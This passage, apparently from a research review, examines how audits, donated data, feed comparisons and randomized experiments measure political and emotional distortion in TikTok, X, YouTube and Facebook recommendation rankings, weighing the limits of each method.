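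The researchers then built 48 models to estimate how large the skew would be if recommendations depended only on public figures such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The observed skew was much larger than the models predicted, which is evidence against a simple ranking by visible popularity. It doesn't establish that TikTok favoured Republicans, because the company can use measurements that outsiders can't see, such as how long each viewer watched. Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot determine the mechanism.

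The matching also had a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels used to train the accounts belonged to office-holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, so the two groups of accounts differed in the kind of channel they watched as well as in party. If fans of independent creators tend to like more partisan videos, TikTok could have produced some of the skew by grouping the accounts with those fans.

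Pecher and colleagues found the opposite tilt. In January 2026, four accounts that showed equal interest in both sides of US politics received mostly left-leaning videos. The two audits took place more than a year apart and their accounts behaved differently, so neither result refutes the other. Any claim about TikTok's political slant should include a date and a description of the accounts.

### Language models as users of X

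Scripted accounts behave monotonously. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, instead used the language model GPT-4o to choose each account's reaction to each post. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. Twenty of these were controls, and three other groups of 20 had a different age, gender or location. The instructions to the model stayed the same, so the researchers could vary the information X had about a user without changing how that user would react to a given post.

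The 1,120 accounts ran for 24 days from election day in November 2024 and recorded over 200,000 appearances of posts. They alternated between the For You feed and the chronological Following feed. Amplification is how much more exposure something gets under the ranking than under a stated baseline, and here the formula was

A = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

If toxic posts made up 12 per cent of the For You feed and 8 per cent of the Following feed, For You would be amplifying them by 50 per cent. Morosini and colleagues found that For You amplified toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts, but did not significantly amplify left-leaning ones. Accounts with right-leaning personas saw left-leaning posts less often in For You than in Following.

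These results reflect the combined effect of everything that changes when a user switches feeds. For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the researchers can't tell whether the candidate pool or the scoring formula caused the difference. The baseline isn't independent of X's recommendations either, because the model chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts. The measured amplification also depends on how GPT-4o simulates, say, a committed conservative, and the researchers told it to react to at least one post in five.

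Changing the age, gender or location that X could observe made little difference on average. For particular personas, there were about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, so roughly half of these effects are probably false alarms. X may respond to these attributes differently for different people, but each effect needs a repeat test.

### YouTube's news page for a viewer with no history

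Another approach is to use accounts with no viewing history. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) studied YouTube's French news section during the 12 weeks before the first round of the 2022 presidential election. In each of more than 12,000 sessions, a fresh browser opened the section's page, played a random video from it and let autoplay choose four more. The software also recorded the 1.31 million recommendations shown beside the videos.

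YouTube's own creators had an advantage over established news organisations. Television channels did better than newspapers and radio stations. Far-left and far-right politicians were disproportionately visible, and following autoplay did not correct the imbalance.

Figeac and colleagues describe this as a structural bias that exists before user preferences have any effect. The sessions exclude the individual viewer's preferences, but YouTube trains its models on everyone else's behaviour, so a politician whose supporters watch and share a lot can do well even when the account has no history. How much each politician posts also matters. The audit shows what a newcomer would have seen, which is useful to know before an election, but it doesn't separate the ranking from the audience as a whole.

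What newcomers see may also be a poor guide to what other users see. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* found that real people who searched for anti-vaccine material received more pro-vaccine videos and fewer irrelevant ones than clean browsers did. An auditor relying on clean browsers would have underestimated how much YouTube responded to these searches with pro-vaccine videos.

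### Counterfactual bots

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. They took sequences of 120 videos from a panel of US desktop users. Four accounts watched the first 60 videos of a sequence, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar, and the third a random video from the homepage.

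The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated

user preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

They did this for 125 histories, including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels, and repeated most of them. Under all three rules, people's own paths were on average more partisan than the recommended ones. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video in the copied history. The standard deviation across videos is 0.08, so thirty more far-right videos would widen the difference by roughly one standard deviation. A test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

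In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations had almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but the homepage still showed a few after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that consumption mostly reflects individual preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. The result is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 routinely drew partisan viewers toward more extreme videos. But the design can't separate users' preferences from the influence of earlier recommendations. The person's own path probably included videos that YouTube had recommended, so it doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. If years of recommendations had helped to form someone's tastes, the formula would count the result as the user's preference.

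A recommender can also make some people's viewing less extreme and other people's more extreme. If 8 per cent of the videos it showed everyone were extreme, someone who would otherwise choose 20 per cent would see fewer, and someone who would choose 2 per cent would see more. The findings from the French audit and the counterfactual bots could therefore both be right, although the small differences for centrist viewers suggest that YouTube had little of this effect in the United States.

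The paper lists several other limits. The data exclude phones, and the accounts compressed several months of a person's viewing into two or three days. YouTube had also already changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so nobody can now repeat the experiment on the earlier system.

### Why a response to a signal doesn't reveal the objective

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated account that learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking or skipping, make TikTok recommend more videos with a chosen topic and mood. In one test it received twice as much negative mental-health content as a comparison account. A regulator could use such a tool to find out how easily a user can reach harmful material. But the result doesn't show what TikTok maximises. A like helps to predict clicks, viewing time, retention and satisfaction, so a platform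 maximising any of these would respond to likes in this way.

Auditors learn more when they send conflicting signals. The accounts that used TikTok's "not interested" button watched each cooking video before rejecting it. Cooking then almost disappeared from their feeds, so the ranking can't simply have been repeating whatever they had watched for longest. Several objectives could still explain this result. For example, a company that cared only about total viewing time might act on the button if people who press it tend to leave when the platform ignores them.

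Automated accounts are also unrealistic. Real people have several interests, follow friends, get bored and build up histories over years, whereas most audit accounts are a few days or weeks old. Platforms may show new accounts a wider mix of content to learn about them. An audit can therefore describe the first week of use well but be a poor guide to what long-standing users see.

Platforms also try to detect automated accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 runs, but only 323 succeeded, and stronger detection by TikTok ended their data collection a few days after the election. Such failures can bias a comparison if one group of accounts fails more often than another. Morosini and colleagues checked for this and found no evidence of it. A harder problem is that a platform could recognise automated accounts and leave them running with an unusual feed. Pecher and colleagues report that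 TikTok banned none of their accounts, but TikTok may still have treated them differently from ordinary users.

### How much distortion appears without engagement ranking

If a pattern also appears on platforms that don't rank by engagement, the ranking can't be its only cause. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed almost 11 million posts linking to news sites, most of them from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, LinkedIn and Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. The study compared posts by the same person, so that differences in followers or writing skill between people would not affect the result.

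On all seven platforms, people got more likes and reshares when they linked to lower-quality sites. The difference between the lowest- and highest-rated sites was about 7 per cent. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement, so engagement-based ranking isn't necessary to produce it. The effect of political slant varied by platform, with news doing better on platforms that shared its slant.

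The study is observational, and a person may choose different topics or write differently when linking to a tabloid. Only people who share both kinds of news contribute much to the estimate. The pattern comes more from weak results for well-known outlets, such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, than from unusual success for the worst sites. The study does not cover Facebook, YouTube or TikTok.

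The result doesn't rule out distortion by ranking systems either, because it measures how people react to posts, not what they see. A formula that rewards predicted reactions could turn a 7 per cent difference in engagement into a much larger difference in exposure, because a small lead in score can decide which post comes first. The difference in exposure could also be smaller. On X, the only platform with data on views, link quality was about a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement. This may be because X's ranking or the structure of its network limited how far low-quality links spread.

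Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, approached the question by simulation at the University of Amsterdam. They created 500 artificial users with a language model, based on respondents to a US election survey, and let them post, repost and follow each other over 10,000 steps. Three familiar problems appeared:

- About 92 per cent of follows stayed within the same political group.
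- Ten per cent of posts received 90 per cent of the reposts.
- More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

In Larooij and Törnberg's basic model, half of each user's timeline was posts by strangers that had attracted many reposts. That is a simple engagement ranking, so the model doesn't support their argument that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or optimisation for engagement.

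The fairer test is their chronological version, which chose the strangers' posts by time instead of engagement. The most-followed user then had 56 followers on average, down from 203, so the engagement ranking accounted for much of the inequality in the simulation. The political separation remained. The link between partisanship and influence became stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more in an unfiltered feed.

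These findings depend on whether a language model follows and reposts as people do. The model may have learned an exaggerated picture of partisans from its training text. Two other models gave similar patterns, but they could share the same fault. The partisan advantage was also weak, and in one of the five runs it nearly vanished. Larooij and Törnberg call their results a starting point and say that such simulations are hard to check against real data.

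A later simulation did include such a check. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) showed real posts from X to 13,835 artificial users and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Adding more news had an effect in the same direction as in an experiment on people, and of similar size for the amount added. Moving news to a prominent position had the largest effect of the three. The check covered the artificial users' reactions to news over a short period, but it did not cover the slow growth of a network, on which the Amsterdam results depend.

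### Dividing the result among ranking, users and creators

Even perfect measurements might not give a single answer to how much of a distortion comes from the ranking. Suppose creators start writing more hostile posts after a platform introduces an engagement ranking. The table gives the share of hostile posts in an average feed, with invented numbers:

| | Creators' original posts | Creators' adapted posts |
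|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 10% | 16% |
| Ranked feed | 18% | 30% |

The share has risen by 20 points, from 10 to 30 per cent. The ranking adds 8 points if creators keep posting as before, but 14 points once they have adapted. Which figure to use depends on whether the effect being measured should include creators' adaptation.

An audit with automated accounts can measure only the right-hand column, because it takes place after creators have adapted. It would find a difference of 14 points. But if creators changed their posts only because of the ranking, as the Polish party said it had on Facebook, the ranking caused all 20 points. Someone who saw only the audit might blame creators or users for the 16 per cent in the chronological feed.

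Users can affect the baseline in the same way. A chronological feed contains posts from accounts a person follows, and the ranked feed may have introduced that person to many of them. To measure the whole effect, an investigator needs posts and follow lists from before and after a ranking change, preferably with records of what the same creators posted elsewhere over the same period.

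## Comparing the feeds of real users

The feeds of real accounts show what a ranking system does for the people who use it, but researchers can't control what those people did beforehand. Many studies deal with this by comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment.

Two studies of X work this way. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared feeds in February 2023, before Twitter became X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used feeds collected in September and October 2024. Both teams had to collect feeds, choose a comparison, label posts and survey users, and a choice at any of these steps can change the result.

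### Collecting the feeds

Both teams asked volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can read the pages a browser loads. The 2023 extension copied the first ten tweets of the ranked feed, covering the page meanwhile so that people couldn't read them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements. The 2024 extension copied the For You and Following feeds together, then recorded likes, reposts and replies for 24 hours.

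People who agree to share their feeds may differ from other users. According to the supplement to a preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), people agreed to take part 2,504 times over four rounds, which produced 1,730 usable sets of answers from 806 people. About 18 per cent of the attempts failed at the extension. Some people chose not to use it. For others it clashed with another extension or with a new page layout that Twitter was testing on them, so Twitter's own experiments affected whose feeds the researchers could see.

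Of the participants, 53 per cent were under 35, compared with 33 per cent of regular Twitter users in a national survey. Democrats made up 56 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in the survey. Epstein and colleagues set quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Quotas correct the balance between such groups but can't remove differences between people who will install a researcher's software and people who won't.

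This kind of extension also works only in a desktop browser, so it misses likes and replies that people make on their phones, and anything the platform does differently in its app.

Data donation can cover phone use. European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and TikTok's copy includes a viewing history. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), Savvas Zannettou and colleagues built a system through which 347 users anonymised and donated this file. A donated history lists what someone watched but not what else TikTok could have shown them, so researchers have to construct a comparison. The researchers also could not look up descriptions for about 0.8 million of the 4.9 million different videos in the donations, because those videos had already been deleted or made private.

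### Choosing the comparison feed

A chronological baseline reflects whom a person follows, but it favours accounts that post often. In the 2023 data, Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones, and *The New York Times* appeared 529 and 135 times. The ranked feed may therefore look angrier partly because it contains fewer news headlines. A baseline with one recent post from each followed account would help show how much this matters.

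Like the audit of X with GPT-4o personas, the 2023 comparison mixes the effects of the candidate pool and the scoring. Participants followed the accounts behind 57 per cent of the ranked tweets and 69 per cent of the chronological ones. Epstein and colleagues instead looked only at posts from followed accounts and examined which ones X had promoted into For You. That comes closer to isolating the scoring, but it leaves out any distortion from recommended accounts that users don't follow.

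Researchers can make the same comparison for single accounts. Elon Musk appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, or about 8 per cent of ranked tweets. No other account gained more than 144 appearances. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. Milli and colleagues call the amplification abnormally high. It fits the hypothesis that the ranking system favours certain speakers, but Musk's tweets may also have had unusually high predicted engagement. An investigator would need the engagement predictions to distinguish between these explanations.

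### Labelling the posts

In 2023 the participants judged whether each tweet expressed anger or hostility. The researchers then had GPT-4, a language model, label the same tweets as a check. The two sets of labels mostly showed effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Among political tweets, the ranking's effect on anger was about twice as large with GPT-4's labels as with the participants'. GPT-4's labels also showed less happiness in the ranked feed, whereas the participants' showed no significant difference. Readers' politics can bias their judgement, while GPT-4 was given only the text, without pictures or linked pages, and gave usable answers for only 88 per cent of the tweets.

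Values are harder to label than anger. The 2024 study used a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and hedonism. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built its labelling model from 1,079 Americans' ratings of 5,211 posts. Raters all agreed that the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" expressed concern for equality and not tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

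The table shows how well different labels matched one person's ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Source of the labels | Average correlation with one person's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
| Another person | 0.20 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.29 |
| The trained model, adjusted to that person | 0.33 |

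The measure penalises small disagreements heavily. If two people each see only one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is −0.05 even though they agree on the other 17. Still, 0.33 is low, and the model was trained and tested only on posts from the 63 per cent that GPT-4o had judged comprehensible.

Random labelling errors mostly weaken the patterns researchers look for, but systematic errors can create false ones. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. If so, labels adjusted to each user could exaggerate how well the accounts that user follows match the user's values.

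### Anger and hostility on Twitter in 2023

The 2023 participants answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. The analysis starts from a difference within each person:

effect = average over users of (mean answer for ranked tweets − mean answer for chronological tweets)

Milli and colleagues divided this by the standard deviation of users' averages in the chronological feed. The ranking's effect on anger was 0.47 standard deviations, which is only about 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 4, because most tweets expressed no anger in either feed. Percentages are easier to interpret, so the last column gives them, using the amplification formula from earlier.

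| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets expressing anger | 18% | 26% | 41% |
| Political tweets expressing anger | 52% | 62% | 19% |
| Political tweets hostile to the author's opponents | 37% | 44% | 20% |
| Tweets the reader didn't want | 13% | 13% | −1% |
| Political tweets the reader didn't want | 16% | 22% | 35% |

An earlier version of the paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, gives slightly higher figures for hostility, 38 and 46 per cent, but nearly the same gap.

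Participants rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological one. They wanted a smaller share of the political tweets in the ranked feed, but still wanted 56 per cent of them, compared with 60 per cent in the chronological feed. It would therefore be wrong to summarise the paper as showing that people don't want what the algorithm picks.

The ranking didn't reduce the share of political tweets from the other side either. That share doubled from 8 to 16 per cent for left-leaning participants and was 21 per cent in both feeds for right-leaning participants. The extra tweets from opponents may partly explain why left-leaning users wanted fewer of the political tweets, though these users may also have disliked the tone of some of them.

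After reading ranked tweets, participants felt angrier but slightly happier, and they felt worse about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had predicted less anger, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back. Their prediction was wrong, which suggests that it is risky to deduce a system's effects from its presumed objective.

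The survey covered only the first ten tweets in each feed. An earlier audit found that people see about 30 in a session, and a few memorable tweets may affect someone more than the average does. Answering questions about 20 tweets in a row could also have tired participants, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

### A trial re-ranking by stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the tweets in the first two. There were usually fewer than 20 because some tweets appeared in both feeds. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed, with ties broken at random.

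This feed was only slightly angrier than the chronological one, by 0.11 standard deviations compared with 0.47 for Twitter's ranking. It was also much less hostile than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all of that reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The rule for breaking ties mattered. Participants wanted nearly two-thirds of the tweets, so many of them must have had more than ten tweets tied for the top score, with only ten places to fill. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became less hostile than the chronological baseline, and participants rated it just as highly. Ranking by what users want can therefore produce several different feeds, and the choice among them can affect hostility more than the users' preferences do.

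The high ratings were guaranteed, because the researchers used the same answers to build the feed and to judge it. A platform would have to predict those answers. Nobody used the new feed, so the trial can't show how much time or engagement Twitter would have lost by adopting it.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a related approach, in which users chose how much weight to give the values they wanted to see in their feeds. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. Whether a feed should follow stated preferences is a separate value judgement.

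### Values and promotion on X in 2024

Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users how important each of the 19 values was to them. They then estimated how the values expressed in a post from a followed account affected its chance of appearing in For You. Posts expressing obedience to rules, security for society or tradition were more likely to appear there, while posts expressing caring, dependability or concern for nature were less likely to.

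To compare these estimates with what people said they valued, the team used a rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's rank for the user and its rank by promotion. A result of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. Take one user and four values, with invented ranks:

| Value | Importance to the user | Promotion by the feed | d² |
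|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Tolerance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Achievement | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tradition | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. This feed tends to rank things higher when the user cares about them less.

These are the real averages:

| | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | No difference by party | No difference by party |
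| Values X promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X promoted, replication | Not given | −0.20 | +0.04 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and X's selection from those accounts slightly favoured posts that went against them. The replication confirmed the gap between the parties, but the Republican result changed sign. The safest conclusion is that the posts X promoted clashed with Democrats' values and had little overall relation to Republicans'.

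Users' own impressions were an unreliable measure of how well the algorithm matched their values. Democrats rated the match lower than Republicans did, and it was lower for them, but both groups overestimated it.

The paper describes a single promotion estimate for each value. If those estimates come from X's overall tendencies, the negative link could arise without X having learned anything about individual users. A feed that promoted tradition over caring for everyone would clash with anyone who ranks caring first, and it would clash more with Democrats if more of them rank it first. The best-known explanation of the result, by contrast, is about what X learns from each person.

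### Whether X learned from angry replies

That explanation describes a feedback loop in which a user replies to an objectionable post, X treats the reply as a sign of interest, and the user then gets more such posts. Observation supports only some of these steps.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| X promoted posts that clashed with users' values | Observed in recorded feeds, with values labelled by a model |
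| Users liked and reposted posts that matched their values | Observed over 24 hours |
| Democrats replied to posts that clashed with theirs | Observed, but the link is weak (−0.07) |
| Those replies were angry | Inferred from the clash of values |
| X gave replies a large weight in autumn 2024 | Inferred from a file published in 2023 |
| Replying caused X to show more such posts | Inferred, since nobody varied the replies |

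The data include very few replies. The team recorded 961 value-labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies across both parties. A few participants who replied often could have produced the pattern.

Epstein and colleagues write that X weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. That ratio matches the 2023 file, but no published weights cover autumn 2024. Replies are also rarer than likes, so under the 2023 weights, replies would have had only about 2.6 times the influence of likes in the election-related posts discussed earlier.

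The paper also raises a rival explanation. Posts that gathered many reactions across X tended to match Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If X promoted posts popular across the platform, Democrats would see posts that clashed with their values even if they never replied to anything. Researchers could separate the explanations by checking whether Democrats who reply often have more mismatched feeds than Democrats who never reply. An audit with cloned accounts, half of which reply to objectionable posts, would be a stronger test.

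In the paper, the researchers say only that the loop is possible and that others must test it causally. Their article for Fast Company Middle East went further and called the weight on replies "the smoking gun". Likes and reposts, which made up the great majority of the recorded engagement, went to posts that matched users' values. This contradicts Stanford HAI's statement that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein called the study observational and declined to say why the parties differed.

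The best support for the loop came from Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product. Bier responded that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. He said this was "no longer true" because the July boost for friends' posts had cut ragebait to about a tenth of its earlier level. An insider's account of the mechanism is valuable, particularly when the insider admits a fault. But Bier had a reason to say that X had fixed the problem, and 404 Media reports no data behind the claimed reduction.

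### How much of a TikTok feed past behaviour explains

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the donated TikTok histories to estimate how many videos TikTok had chosen because of a user's earlier behaviour. They analysed the first 1,000 videos in each of 220 donors' histories, and counted a video as personalised if it had a link to the person's earlier behaviour, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the last 50 videos they had liked or watched to the end, having the same creator as a recent video, or coming from an account they followed.

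About half of the videos had such a link. Some links arise by chance, because many unrelated videos share hashtags. To measure this, the researchers shuffled videos between users, and 20 per cent still had a link. For five automated accounts that behaved at random, the figure was 31 per cent.

Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok drew on users' interests for 30 to 50 per cent of videos. The lower figure comes from subtracting the 20 per cent of chance links. That subtracts slightly too much, because a video that TikTok did personalise can also have a chance link. If p is the personalised share, m the measured share and b the share of other videos that have a link by chance, then

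m = p + (1 − p)·b, so p = (m − b) / (1 − b)

With m at 50 per cent and b at 20 per cent, p is about 38 per cent. It falls to about 28 per cent with the automated accounts as the baseline, although TikTok may have personalised their feeds a little too.

Shared hashtags are a crude measure of whether two videos are related, since two cooking videos may have no hashtag in common and unrelated videos may share one. The researchers also chose the kinds of link that best separated real feeds from shuffled ones, which could make the difference look larger than it would in new data.

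They next compared the 40 users with the most personalised feeds with the 40 who had the least:

| | Least personalised | Most personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Videos the user liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from followed accounts | 2% | 30% |
| Average share of each video watched | 84% | 93% |
| Videos skipped within a second | 9% | 11% |

Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows were the main drivers of personalisation. Their conclusion is partly circular, because their definition of a personalised video included links to likes and follows. When someone likes more videos, later videos have more chances to match one of them, even if TikTok ignores likes. An earlier study with automated accounts also found that follows and likes had the most influence, and it is better evidence because the researchers controlled what the accounts did. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation with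 over 100 automated accounts found that watch time alone had a strong effect.

The other half of the feed is hard to interpret. TikTok may have been testing new subjects to learn what a person liked, or adding variety to bring people back. The researchers mention both possibilities, and a viewing history can't distinguish them.

### From feeds to objectives

The 2023 comparison bears most directly on user satisfaction, one of the six hypotheses set out earlier. The average rating, on the scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 for the chronological tweets, 0.53 for Twitter's ranking and 0.89 for the re-ranked feed. Twitter could therefore have shown people many more tweets they said they wanted, using only tweets it already had available. This is good evidence that the ranking did not achieve the highest possible stated satisfaction with individual tweets. It is weaker evidence about what Twitter was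 trying to achieve, because the researchers had people's answers, which Twitter could only guess.

The results are less useful for telling whether a ranking system maximises clicks, viewing time or retention. If angry posts hold attention and draw reactions, a formula built for any of the three could promote them. The 2024 data have the same limitation, and neither study shows which metrics managers used to approve changes.

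The results also go out of date quickly. The 2023 data were two years old when the paper on them appeared in March 2025, and the 2024 data were nearly as old when the paper on them appeared in August 2026. By then X had installed a new ranking model and changed how it weighted replies, so headlines in the present tense described a system that no longer existed. The older study is easier to interpret in one respect, because Twitter published its code about a month after the data collection ended. Investigators can compare those feeds with a formula from nearly the same date.

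Without X's cooperation, volunteers who kept the same extension installed through the summer of 2026 could have tested whether angry replies were the main cause of the mismatch. If they were, the mismatch should have shrunk after the July change, especially for people who often reply to strangers. The test would work only if X changed little else in the same weeks.

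## Experiments that change the ranking, and who controls them

Recorded feeds show what a ranking puts in front of people. To learn how it affects them, researchers have to give similar people different rankings and compare the results. A platform can run such an experiment at any time. Outsiders need the platform's cooperation, a setting it offers users, or software that rearranges the feed before users see it.

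### What random assignment can identify

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 5,000 US users. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed, and they were older, more likely to have a college education and more reliant on X for news than the others. Simply comparing the two groups' politics would mix the effect of the feed with that of these differences.

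When researchers assign users to different feeds at random, the groups are alike on average in everything except the feed, even in traits nobody measured. The difference between the groups' average outcomes therefore estimates the effect of the ranking.

This works only if one person's outcome doesn't depend on other people's feeds. On a social network it does depend on them, because someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that other people found through the ranking and reposted. A test on a small share of users therefore estimates what happens when one person switches feeds, which may differ from what would happen if everyone did.

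### When an effect is evidence of an objective

A ranking that maximises viewing time should produce more of it than a chronological feed does. If people spent just as long on a chronological feed, that would be evidence against the viewing-time hypothesis. If they spent less, the result would fit that hypothesis, but it would also fit a ranking that maximises retention, revenue or even satisfaction, since people may stay longer on a feed they like.

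A gap between two outcomes is more informative. Suppose that removing a ranking cuts viewing time by 20 per cent, while users' satisfaction ratings fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. One investigator thinks the ranking maximises satisfaction and predicted that the ratings would fall by 0.10. Another thinks it maximises viewing time and predicted no change in the ratings. How well each prediction fits the survey is proportional to

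exp(−(x − m)² / (2s²))

where x is the measured fall, m is the predicted fall and s is the standard error, which measures how imprecise the survey is. With these invented numbers:

| Standard error | Fit of the satisfaction hypothesis | Fit of the viewing-time hypothesis | Odds in favour of viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.92 | About 3 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.61 | About 1,800 to 1 |

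The imprecise survey hardly separates the hypotheses, and many real surveys are imprecise. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom move satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. The odds also depend on the predicted fall of 0.10. A company could aim for satisfaction but predict it badly, and then removing its ranking would barely lower the ratings.

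### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

In the best-known test of this kind, academics worked with Meta to study its platforms during the 2020 US election campaign. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the ordinary ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

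| Effect of the chronological feed | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Down about 20% | Down about 10% |
| Share of views going to untrustworthy sources | Up 70% | Up 20% |
| Political attitudes | Little detectable change | Little detectable change |

The fall in time spent may take months to develop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook test of a roughly chronological feed in which time spent had fallen 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. If the two feeds were similar, an experiment as short as the usual launch test would have missed most of the loss.

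These results are strong evidence that Facebook's ranking wasn't unrelated to time spent. They don't show that time spent was the target, because a formula that rewarded comments or return visits could have had the same effect. The lack of change in political attitudes doesn't help identify the objective, since none of the six hypotheses requires the ranking to change anyone's politics.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less, but the researchers again found no change in polarisation or political attitudes. CSMaP's summary of the project, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), describes algorithms as extremely influential in what people experience on the platforms, but reports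 that the changes tested did not sway their attitudes.

### Twitter's chronological holdout

Twitter ran a much longer experiment. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of its users worldwide on a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people in this holdout group saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users. The share of those posts that was borderline abusive was about 8 per cent larger, although Twitter's ranking also used measures of quality.

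*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used the holdout, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to study politicians' tweets. It compared the holdout with a sample of 4 per cent of other users. It calculated amplification with the same formula as the later studies of X, but used the share of people in each group who saw any of the tweets instead of the tweets' share of the feed.

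A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The data covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020.

In six of the countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. Germany showed no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

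Yet when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party may reach the same people. Here are two invented parties with two politicians each, in groups of equal size:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| People each politician reaches, chronological feed | 100 | 100 |
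| People each politician reaches, ranked feed | 200 | 200 |
| People who see both politicians, ranked feed | 100 | 0 |
| People the party reaches, chronological feed | 200 | 200 |
| People the party reaches, ranked feed | 300 | 400 |
| Amplification of the party | 50% | 100% |

The ranking doubles every politician's reach, but party B's combined reach grows twice as much as party A's. So "Twitter amplified the right" describes parties' combined reach, and doesn't imply that a typical right-wing politician had an advantage over a typical left-wing one.

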